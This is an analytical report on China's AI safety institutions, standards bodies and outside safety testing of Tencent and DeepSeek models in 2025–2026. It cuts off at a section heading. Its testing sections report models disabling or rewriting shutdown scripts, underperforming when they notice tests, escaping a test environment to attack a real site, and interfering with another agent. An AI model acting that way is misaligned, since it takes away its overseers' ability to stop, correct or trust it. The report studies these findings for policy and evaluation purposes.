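Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises China's State Council (its cabinet), had chaired an advisory body whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI to stay under human control. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on a national AI governance committee and had warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might lead to human extinction. Andrew Yao, who brought scientific prestige, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that people had found a way to create a "new species" many times more powerful than themselves,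 and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, knew how to present these concerns to diplomats.

Their opportunity came in November 2023 at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain had invited China despite considerable controversy, and China signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The Chinese group now had an example to follow and an argument that would appeal to officials who cared little about extinction, because China would need a similar body to take part in international discussions of AI safety.

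In June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute at a Beijing conference, and several Chinese panellists said they would like one. A month later the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets policy for the next five years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. The decision didn't specify the risks, and the official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutes, and several websites claimed to represent the Chinese one. That September, Zeng showed a UN audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but the government announced nothing for months.

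CnAISDA launched in Paris on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit. Its members are Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Because CnAISDA is a coalition, the government could support it without choosing between rival institutions. CCID is an unusual member because it works mostly on industrial development and has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may coordinate the group or represent development interests.

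The balance between safety and development also affects CnAISDA's name, which puts "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese. Even Tsinghua wasn't consistent, as its Institute for AI International Governance used the Chinese order in English the day after the launch, in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

### What CnAISDA does

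In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Britain's institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's main job was to speak for China abroad, and it did not test models itself.

Its founding text was still quite bold. It called for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might threaten human existence. The Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds, which would be much harder to agree on.

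At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Chinese developers repeated the voluntary safety commitments they had made the previous December, this time under CnAISDA's name and with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek, which had signed in December, was not among the signatories. The same article reported that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful economic planning body, had publicly confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA. Outsiders still could not tell which part of the government, if any, oversaw it.

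CnAISDA was doing somewhat more by July 2026. It held a private evening discussion in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, outlines the discussion. Yao described his Tsinghua team's latest safety benchmarks and its work on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, spoke on safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scheme for rating how mature an organisation's safety work is. CnAISDA now says it will represent China and also advance research on evaluating frontier AI.

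That is more technical than anything in Paris, but Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory did the work and would presumably have done it anyway. There is no public sign that CnAISDA has acquired its own testers, a budget or the right to examine a company's unreleased model. The 2025 description therefore still holds in late 2026, except that CnAISDA has more of its members' test results to show foreigners.

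*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable. Triolo thinks foreigners may have been wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute, because Beijing often spreads responsibility for a strategic technology across several overlapping bodies. In his view, Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing frontier models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's separate Beijing institute work out which risks to test for and why.

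This is a fair description of who is good at what. But CnAISDA cannot order a developer to say whether anyone tested a particular Chinese model before release, even if a foreign official wants to know, and apparently neither can any of the laboratories in it.

### China and the international network of institutes

Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. China was not a member when the network first met in San Francisco that November, but individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

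DigiChina, a Stanford project, reported several guesses about the reason for China's absence from the network. Chinese bureaucracy may have moved too slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. The first guess no longer explains China's absence, because CnAISDA has existed since February 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) shows that the same ten members met in Seoul in July 2026. India announced an institute in January 2025 and isn't a member either, so China's absence doesn't prove that the network has a rule against it.

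The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name might suit China better, since measurement is less political than safety, but China has still not been invited.

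Members of the network have also run joint tests of AI models, but there is no public record of a Chinese institute taking part. According to AI Safety in China, a November 2025 report co-led by Zeng observed that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border safety evaluations and called for a wider system centred on the UN.

Chinese researchers can still download what the network publishes, including the guidance it finished in Seoul, which explains how to choose a benchmark, make two laboratories' results comparable and find out the most a model can do. However, Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should withhold some material, such as dangerous biological test questions and details of successful jailbreaks. Evaluators who run tests together may be able to share this material privately, while a Chinese institute would have to produce its own.

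Some contact takes place outside the network. Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Working with BAAI is harder for American institutions because it has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since March 2025. The list does not forbid conversation, but an American scientist who wants to compare test methods with BAAI may find it hard to tell when conversation becomes technology transfer.

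China is meanwhile building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Graylin and colleagues describe it as mainly a way to provide training and computing to developing countries. It includes no major Western democracy, so it is unlikely to bring Chinese testers closer to the British or American institutes.

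### CAICT and the standards committee

Unlike CnAISDA, CAICT deals regularly with companies in China. Its industry alliance helps it persuade developers to take part in tests that the law doesn't require. According to ChinAI, CAICT planned to run its 2026 assessments in June and July and then issue certificates. The tests cover areas such as the safety of coding models and AI smartphones.

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024 and expanded it on 10 February 2026. The new version adds a frontier safety category that covers deception, loss of control, signs of self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. The expansion came less than three months after the CAICT report that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. That report also noted that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with China's laws and values.

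AI Safety in China reported that CAICT's announced testing programme for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks in the benchmark, and that its first results were about AI agents on phones and other devices. It was unclear when CAICT would test for the rest or publish its findings.

TC260 wrote the generative AI standard with the list of 31 risks, so companies have reason to watch what it drafts next. Until 2026, one of its groups handled AI together with other new technologies such as quantum computing. On 20 March that year, it set up a separate AI safety working group, WG9, under Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory.

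Zhou's four vice-chairs are Wei Kai of CAICT, Sheng Xiaobao of the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute, Zhang Zhen of CNCERT (the national team that responds to cyberattacks), and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The last three come from bodies that mainly deal with policing, hackers or the security of computer systems. They may take deceptive AI agents very seriously, but they are likely to see such agents first as a cybersecurity problem.

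At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. TC260's priorities for the year, published four days later, were more practical and included agent safety, safeguards, data protection and services that imitate human companions. Loss of control was not a heading, though agent safety could cover much of it. By May the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

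### What a seat gives a researcher

Several of CnAISDA's leading figures also hold posts that matter more in domestic policy.

| Person | Main post | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou Bowen | Director, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chair, TC260's AI safety working group |
| Wei Kai | CAICT | Vice-chair of the same group |
| Xue Lan | Dean, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Adviser to the State Council |
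| Zeng Yi | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Member of a national AI governance committee; head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance |

Most of the people who created CnAISDA already had connections to officials, which is largely why they were able to create it. Singer and colleagues expect its main effect to come through the extra standing it gives its members at home. For example, a Tsinghua professor who has just hosted a British delegation may find it easier to get a meeting at a ministry.

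The standards group probably gives ordinary researchers more. Its May meeting in Shanghai brought together over 350 people from more than 200 organisations. Suppose a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory proposes a standard test of whether an agent stops when its user tells it to. An engineer from a large developer objects that agents often finish the current step first, so half the products on the market would fail. The researcher has learned something about commercial agents that the developer may never publish, and she has an engineer to contact the next time she finds something odd.

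CAICT's alliance holds similar meetings attended by more officials. Its February 2026 plenary included companies, academics, a former vice minister, a deputy head of the industry ministry's science and technology department, and CAICT's president, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. That month, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety in an effort led by the alliance.

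CAICT's own staff have the best access. CAICT anonymises most of the results it publishes, so a reader learns that a product failed a test but not who made it. The staff who ran the test know, and can presumably ask the developer what went wrong. This safety knowledge is unpublished, and a professor in California could not get it. That fits the hypothesis that some Chinese researchers are insiders of a second system.

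Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University both have well-known safety groups, but neither university belongs to CnAISDA. A doctoral student at either may hear about a draft standard if their supervisor attends the meetings. Without such a supervisor, the student probably has no more access to Alibaba's internal results than a student in Leeds. Western academics can also join standards committees in their own countries, so a seat on one does not by itself give Chinese researchers an advantage.

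Even good access may reveal little about frontier risks. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, Chinese frontier regulation does not require regular red-teaming and relies mostly on researchers' ethics and on their reporting problems to the government in time. If the labs have not looked for deception in their models, neither their engineers nor the officials who meet them can say how common it is.

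Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most technically capable tester in China, partly because it trains large models itself. But this also makes it a competitor of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, which gives them a reason not to volunteer early access to their models. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could legally demand such access.

### Loss of control in the 2026 framework

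TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The framework is guidance that sets out risks and measures to address them. If the researchers around CnAISDA and the standards group influence policy, their influence should be visible in this framework.

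TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) does take their concerns seriously. It warns in its preface that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun their ability to predict and control it. One of its five principles is about trustworthy use and "preventing loss of control". The section on models describes systems that obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions.

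A box in the framework gives examples from what it calls industry reports. Some models reportedly altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse. In the last example, models broke out of their isolated environment and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The framework does not name these models, but the example closely resembles a summer 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

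A researcher at Apollo would recognise all of these problems, which is some evidence that people who know the safety literature helped write the text. It doesn't show who they were, or whether officials would have included the subject without them.

The best evidence of influence would be an early draft and the expert comments that changed it, but neither seems to be public. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says that TC260 organised the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It names two drafting bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC technical centre. It also mentions unnamed research institutes and companies, so Shanghai AI Laboratory or Tsinghua may well have contributed.

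The timing is ambiguous. Zhou asked his group to anticipate frontier risks six months before the framework came out, but the earlier 2024 and 2025 versions had already covered loss of control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). TC260 therefore took up the subject before Zhou's working group existed, and the 2024 version also came before CnAISDA.

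Some of the wording clearly comes from the Politburo, the party's top leadership. The principle on loss of control calls for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the same three things the Politburo asked for after a study session on AI in April 2025. That July, Premier Li Qiang argued that humanity should always control AI, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. President Xi Jinping is first known to have mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI in July 2026, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. A standards committee under a party-led regulator would be expected to repeat such language, whatever its scientific members thought.

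The leaders must have got the idea from somewhere. The same principle ends by saying that AI must always remain under human control, which is almost exactly what the norms from Xue's advisory body said in 2021. Singer and colleagues thought that CnAISDA's experts might be influencing the leadership, but they too relied mainly on what leaders said and when. An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credited the change in official thinking mostly to the technology itself, and partly to Chinese groups that had promoted the issue. This seems about right, because officials who read about AI agents attacking real websites did not need an expert to tell them that something was wrong, though they may have needed help describing it.

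Close observers also disagree about what the leaders mean by safety. DigiChina doubts that Xi's speech shows concern about alignment as Western researchers understand it. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that in practice safety meant security and control of information. Yet Triolo, at the same conference, heard a leading AI safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". The framework is more specific than the speech, and its passages on deception and hidden abilities are about alignment in the Western sense.

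Researchers have probably shaped how the framework describes loss of control, but there is only weak evidence that they persuaded the government to care about it. The evidence of an effect on companies is even weaker. The framework calls innovation and development the "first priority", and no Chinese developer is known to have changed a test or delayed a model because of the framework. That could change if Zhou's working group turns the box of examples into a national standard that requires models to pass a test before release.

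## Testing for Chinese developers: Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and the groups that assess them

Tencent and DeepSeek both brought in outside safety testers in 2026. Tencent had two firms test its Hy4 model before release, and DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test V4 Pro, which was already on the market. A tester can learn how a model behaves before the public does and sometimes still change the release, so these two cases are the best evidence so far on whether China's safety researchers have become insiders at home.

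### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent announced Hy4 on 4 November 2026, about two months after releasing a preview. According to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Unveils Hy4 Preview* (2026), the preview had 770 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and used about 49 billion of them for each request. Yao Shunyu, who came from OpenAI, leads Tencent's AI platform work. In its announcement, Tencent (2026) promised to release the model's weights and system cards "in the coming days".

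Thorbecke wrote that Tencent, in its 81-page system card, was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in such a document. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) identified the evaluators as two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, which worked with Tencent before the release. Fangcun is a Beijing organisation, and its core members come from Tsinghua, according to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (AsiaOne, 2026).

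Neither Thorbecke nor Stan reports which risks each firm tested, how long it had or what it found. The value of such a job to a safety researcher depends mostly on how much access the developer gives. A tester who can only send prompts to the finished model learns roughly what an early customer learns, while one who gets several versions, sees the model's reasoning and can question the engineers also learns which safeguards Tencent tried and abandoned. Whatever access they had, Fangcun's staff saw how Hy4 behaved before the public did, and no American lab is known to have offered a group in China the same opportunity.

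Tencent's safety work on Hy4 emphasized cyberattacks and biology. Tencent trained the model on defensive security data, and Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, reported that the company limited its cybersecurity training data to reduce the risk of misuse. This suits an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing requests, but can't as easily teach it skills it never learned. In April, the IDAIS scientists had recommended something similar for dangerous biological knowledge. The approach also makes the model less useful to people who defend computer networks, since they need many of the same skills as attackers.

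Hy4 also gained two abilities that matter for loss of control. It can now operate a computer through its graphical interface, and Tencent has used it to improve the infrastructure for training smaller models with the same architecture. Tencent describes this infrastructure work as part of the next stage of "Recursive Self-Improvement". Seven weeks earlier, TC260's safety framework had warned about signs of recursive self-improvement. Speeding up the training of small models is a much smaller step than a model redesigning itself, but outside testers could usefully check how much of this work Hy4 can do without an engineer.

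### DeepSeek's V4 Pro

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, covers the August version of DeepSeek's flagship model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment for a fee that the two sides agreed in advance and that did not depend on the findings. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek had no right to review, change or block the report.

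Concordia AI tested the model as a black box, sending requests through an API and studying the replies without looking inside the model. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI ran them both with and without guardrails, which are extra safeguards around a model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. Testing without guardrails matters for V4 Pro because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

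The August version's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit weaknesses in software, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target alone. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help someone troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure. It knew a lot of chemistry, though less than the strongest models in the comparison. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than those of the April version. It avoided persuading people on harmful topics much more often than before, but still less often than the other models.

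The results on loss of control were more mixed. V4 Pro showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long task. But without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. A shutdown script is a short program that turns the model off, and tests of this kind typically leave it where the model can edit it while working on something else. The significance of the difference depends on the number of cases. With 25 in each condition, the counts would be 10 and 3, a gap that chance can occasionally produce. With 200 in each, chance would be very unlikely to explain it.

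V4 Pro also often seemed to notice that it was being tested, especially in the standard tests of shutdown resistance and of agents working against their users. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may resist shutdown more often because it treats the shutdown script as a puzzle that the testers want it to solve. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of how often V4 Pro would resist shutdown in ordinary use. The comparison between the two conditions is probably more reliable, since the model could recognise the test in both.

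The guardrails were also vulnerable. When Concordia AI attacked V4 Pro with adaptive jailbreaks, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Stan noted that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier called the model's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas.

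For comparison, Concordia AI ran Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not offer its API in mainland China, and Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, doesn't explain in its summary of the assessment how it got access to GPT-5.6 Sol. It may have worked through people abroad, or OpenAI may have privately given it access. If it used an unofficial reseller, the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would be unreliable, but the results for the Chinese models would stand.

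The report came out about 15 weeks after the version it tested, and by then DeepSeek had released a newer model, V4.1 Flash. Unless Concordia AI shared the results privately in the summer, they came too late to affect the August release. DeepSeek could still use them for later models, but it did not answer the South China Morning Post's request for comment, so outsiders don't know whether it has changed anything.

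### Tests that need no permission

No one commissioned Fangcun's tests of V4.1 Flash-1017, the version of the newer model that DeepSeek released on 17 October. Fangcun told reporters that DeepSeek had given it no money, free computing or non-public access. It ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public API between 4 and 25 October. Since the model came out almost two weeks into that period, Fangcun presumably spent the first part testing the earlier versions it used for comparison.

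The newer model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a long task, the model also stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere with it. Like Concordia AI, Fangcun warned that the model often appeared to know it was being evaluated.

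The 39% and 40% figures are probably close by coincidence, because the two groups tested different models in different ways. It is more useful to know that both groups saw DeepSeek models resist shutdown and both found something that made it rarer. An explicit instruction takes much less work to add than a set of guardrails, though a developer would have to make sure that it still worked halfway through a task lasting several hours.

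These results also show that the V4 Pro commission required little special access. A group outside China could have used Concordia AI's black-box method by paying for access to the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 in April 2026. It judged V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested but about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Thorbecke reported that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to loss of control.

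Concordia AI therefore probably gained more from its relationship with DeepSeek than from its access to the model. It presumably now knows people at DeepSeek who care about the results and whom it can call when a test produces something strange. A group in Leeds that ran the same tests would have to email a general address and might not get a reply.

### How often Chinese developers publish safety tests

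Thorbecke also cites the finding that only 3.6% of 857 model releases came with a safety report. She doesn't name its source, but the figures match SemiAnalysis's review of nine leading Chinese companies. In that review, 31 models had published results, and the developers of another 13 disclosed something about safety but no results.

The nine companies released 857 models, about 95 each, so the count must include many small or specialised versions as well as flagships. A developer that published a thorough report on its best model and nothing on ten small variants would score 9%. The 3.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often Chinese companies publish tests of their most capable models. But SemiAnalysis found only nine models with results at or before launch, which is very few for almost six years, even if many of the others were minor.

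The count ended before the Hy4 card and the V4 Pro assessment appeared. Adding both would raise the share to about 3.8%.

Companies may also test models without publishing the results. According to Thorbecke, Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu carried out security reviews before it released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed. Moonshot would almost certainly have had to measure those abilities to know that it had reduced them. Its staff therefore probably have results that a well-connected researcher in Beijing could ask about, which makes a relationship with a Chinese developer more valuable than one would guess from the number of published reports.

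Companies had a commercial reason to keep such results private. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, wrote in September 2025 that Chinese firms tended not to publicise risks, because developers have trouble winning over regulators and investors when a model looks risky. A poor reputation for safety can also lose a company customers abroad. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a range of outside testers. A Chinese developer that wants foreign business customers could reasonably decide to hire outside testers too.

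In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers also signed joint safety commitments, promising to red-team their models, set up safety teams and be more open about what the models can do. SemiAnalysis's total doesn't separate the years before and after the signing, so it can't show whether the signatories then published more. Chinese companies seem to have been slow to set up safety teams. ByteDance's department, created in October 2026, was reportedly the first at a Chinese frontier lab, though other companies may have had smaller teams inside their research divisions.

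### The risk framework and the risk monitor

Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory had a method for assessing severe risks well before DeepSeek's commission. Their framework, published in 2025, breaks a harm into three parts: where people deploy the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. For a biological weapon, these might be an open-weight release, a small group with some scientific training, and the model's skill at correcting failed laboratory steps. A developer could reduce the risk by changing any of the three, for example by keeping the model closed.

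Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this method to seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion, strategic deception and AI research without human control. The laboratory set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risks. According to DIGITIMES, the laboratory also warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight, and drew particular attention to two DeepSeek models, versions of V3 and R1.

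The laboratory updated its report in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 authors, including the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, and Lu Chaochao. Zhou chairs TC260's AI safety working group and Lu has signed IDAIS statements, so the laboratory could share a test it develops with a standards committee or a foreign lab through existing contacts.

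Concordia AI's risk monitor gives each model it tracks a Risk Index for each area of risk. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, its first main set of findings, reports that the highest index on record had risen over the previous year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. For cyberattacks, the indices for models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen family peaked early and then fell.

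By May 2026, Concordia AI had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may account for some of that rise, unless Concordia AI also rescored the older models with the new tests.

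The monitor gives developers a reason to talk to Concordia AI, because a company with a bad score will want to know why. CAICT's tests probably start similar conversations in private. In July 2025 CAICT published safety ratings for 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, one model was rated a "controllable" risk, three low and nine medium, so the other two were presumably rated worse.

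### Ties with no public record

Safety researchers have several documented ties to Chinese developers. Concordia AI's chief executive says it helps leading Chinese labs write safety frameworks, and DeepSeek is now a client. Tang Jie, who co-founded Zhipu, is also a professor at Tsinghua. Fangcun, whose core members came from Tsinghua, has worked with Tencent. Peking University researchers wrote a paper on backdoors with Tencent's WeChat AI team.

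Inferring shared knowledge from these ties takes some guesswork. Tang holds two posts, so a Tsinghua colleague could ask him over lunch how Zhipu decided to release GLM 5.3 in stages, but nobody outside knows whether anyone did or whether he would have answered. Professors may also advise developers without either side announcing it, so the public record probably misses some of the closest ties. It may also give too much weight to organisations that publish a lot in English, such as Concordia AI.

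Students who join developers are probably the most important link of this kind. People from the safety groups at Tsinghua, Peking University, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong are obvious candidates for the ten posts on ByteDance's new safety team. If a former student of a Fudan professor takes one of those jobs, the professor can call someone who knows what ByteDance's agents do in internal tests. No one seems to have published a count of such moves. Someone could make a reasonable one by looking up where each first author in Concordia AI's research dataset, usually a student, works three years after the paper. Doing the same for a comparable American university would show whether Chinese students really join frontier labs more often.

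Testers also learn things that don't appear in their reports. As a hypothetical example, suppose Fangcun found that an early version of Hy4 disabled its shutdown software in 30% of tests, Tencent changed the training, and the rate fell to 8%. If the system card gave only the final figure, Fangcun's staff would still know the earlier rate and roughly what Tencent did to reduce it. They would probably have promised to keep this confidential, but it would help them design the next test.

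Few people have ties like these, and those in the public record mostly involve Tsinghua, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI, CAICT and Fangcun, all in Beijing or Shanghai. Anyone can download V4 Pro, but a good doctoral student in Chengdu is unlikely to hear from DeepSeek why the August version is safer than the April one.

### What Western testers receive

Western testers have often worked earlier in a model's life than Concordia AI did on V4 Pro.

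| Model | Outside tester | When | What the tester used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Apollo Research | During training | An early version of the model |
| Fable 5 (2026) | UK AI Security Institute and others | In the weeks before launch | The unreleased model's safeguards |
| Hy4 (2026) | Alice and Fangcun AI | Before release | The unreleased model |
| V4 Pro, August version (2026) | Concordia AI | Report about 15 weeks after the version's date | An API, with and without guardrails |
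| V4.1 Flash-1017 (2026) | Fangcun AI | Within eight days of release | The public API |

Fangcun's work on Hy4 was comparable in timing to the work of Britain's institute on Anthropic's Fable 5. Tencent gave a local group the kind of early look that American labs give to groups in Britain and the United States, and this is the best evidence that some Chinese researchers are insiders of a second system. The early look doesn't show that Fangcun could influence the release, which Apollo tried to do with Claude Opus 4.

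Early access usually comes with restrictions on what the tester may publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's terms. Evaluators could publish tests of the public version without approval. A confidentiality agreement covered work done before release, so OpenAI had to review that work before publication and could ask for cuts. OpenAI also made the final decision on what its system card included from the evaluators' work. METR, an American group that tests what AI agents can do by themselves, still published its full report.

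Formally, DeepSeek gave Concordia AI more freedom than OpenAI gave its early testers. But Concordia AI used a model that anyone could download, so DeepSeek had few secrets to protect. If DeepSeek had shared an unreleased model and its training history, it would probably have wanted to see the report before publication, as OpenAI did. Researchers who want unpublished knowledge may have to accept a confidentiality agreement and learn things that colleagues at other universities cannot.

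Testing before public release may also come too late to prevent harm from a model's use inside the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers finished their work only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff. The same concern applies in China, where Tencent used Hy4 to improve its own training infrastructure before customers had access to the model.

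### Whether paid testers can criticise their clients

A company that hires a safety tester can choose a different one next time, which gives the tester a reason to please it. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest because bond issuers pay for their ratings. Concordia AI's position is more awkward than most because its risk monitor covers 15 developers, including DeepSeek, and it also advises some Chinese labs on their safety frameworks. If it helped a company write a framework and then tested that company's model, it would partly be assessing its own work.

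Concordia AI says it fixed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no control over the findings. "The independence of third parties is key in raising trust in evaluation results," its senior manager Cheng Yuan told the South China Morning Post. Concordia AI also says the European AI Office chose it in 2026 as one of 20 organisations to join a workshop on how qualified and independent third-party evaluators should be.

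The report is better evidence than either of these. A tester trying to please DeepSeek would probably not have published that the company's flagship model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of cases, or that jailbreaks cut its safety scores by up to 65 points. Fangcun, which took no money from DeepSeek, reported a similar mixture of improvement and resistance to shutdown in the newer model. The two reports make it unlikely that DeepSeek bought a favourable verdict, though they don't rule out softer effects, such as a tester leaving out an area where it expects embarrassing results.

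Fangcun may also have a conflict of interest. It published its criticism of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 a week before Tencent launched Hy4, and Tencent's announcement compared the two models on financial tasks, where Hy4 scored 3.04 and V4.1 Flash-1017 scored 2.97. Fangcun was probably already working with Tencent by then. Nothing suggests that Tencent had any part in the DeepSeek tests, and Fangcun's findings were partly favourable to DeepSeek. But a tester that takes no money from the company it tests still isn't independent if it works for that company's rival. Readers could judge this better if Chinese testers listed all their developer clients in each report.

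Another objection is that two sets of outside tests in one month don't establish a regular practice. Both companies published when Chinese officials had just begun to write about loss of control, and that interest could fade. Companies can also choose which models to have tested. DeepSeek commissioned a report on a version that turned out much safer than its predecessor, and it may have expected that result from its own tests. A developer that expected a bad result could choose not to commission a report, and nobody outside the company would know.

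Thorbecke, however, sees a wider change, with Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba taking safety measures at about the same time. DeepSeek, having paid for one assessment, will also find it harder to explain why a more capable model doesn't get one. Both arguments are reasonable, but the work Thorbecke describes at the other three companies is internal, so outside researchers have no part in it. That would change if Moonshot or Alibaba gave a Chinese university group a model before release and let it publish the problems it found.

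## Official talks and technical cooperation: which safety research rivals can share

Tencent can decide who tests its models in Beijing, but Chinese and American testers can compare methods only if both governments at least tolerate it. The two governments have rarely discussed AI with each other. Their officials held one dialogue on it in May 2024 and the next in September 2026.

### The official record

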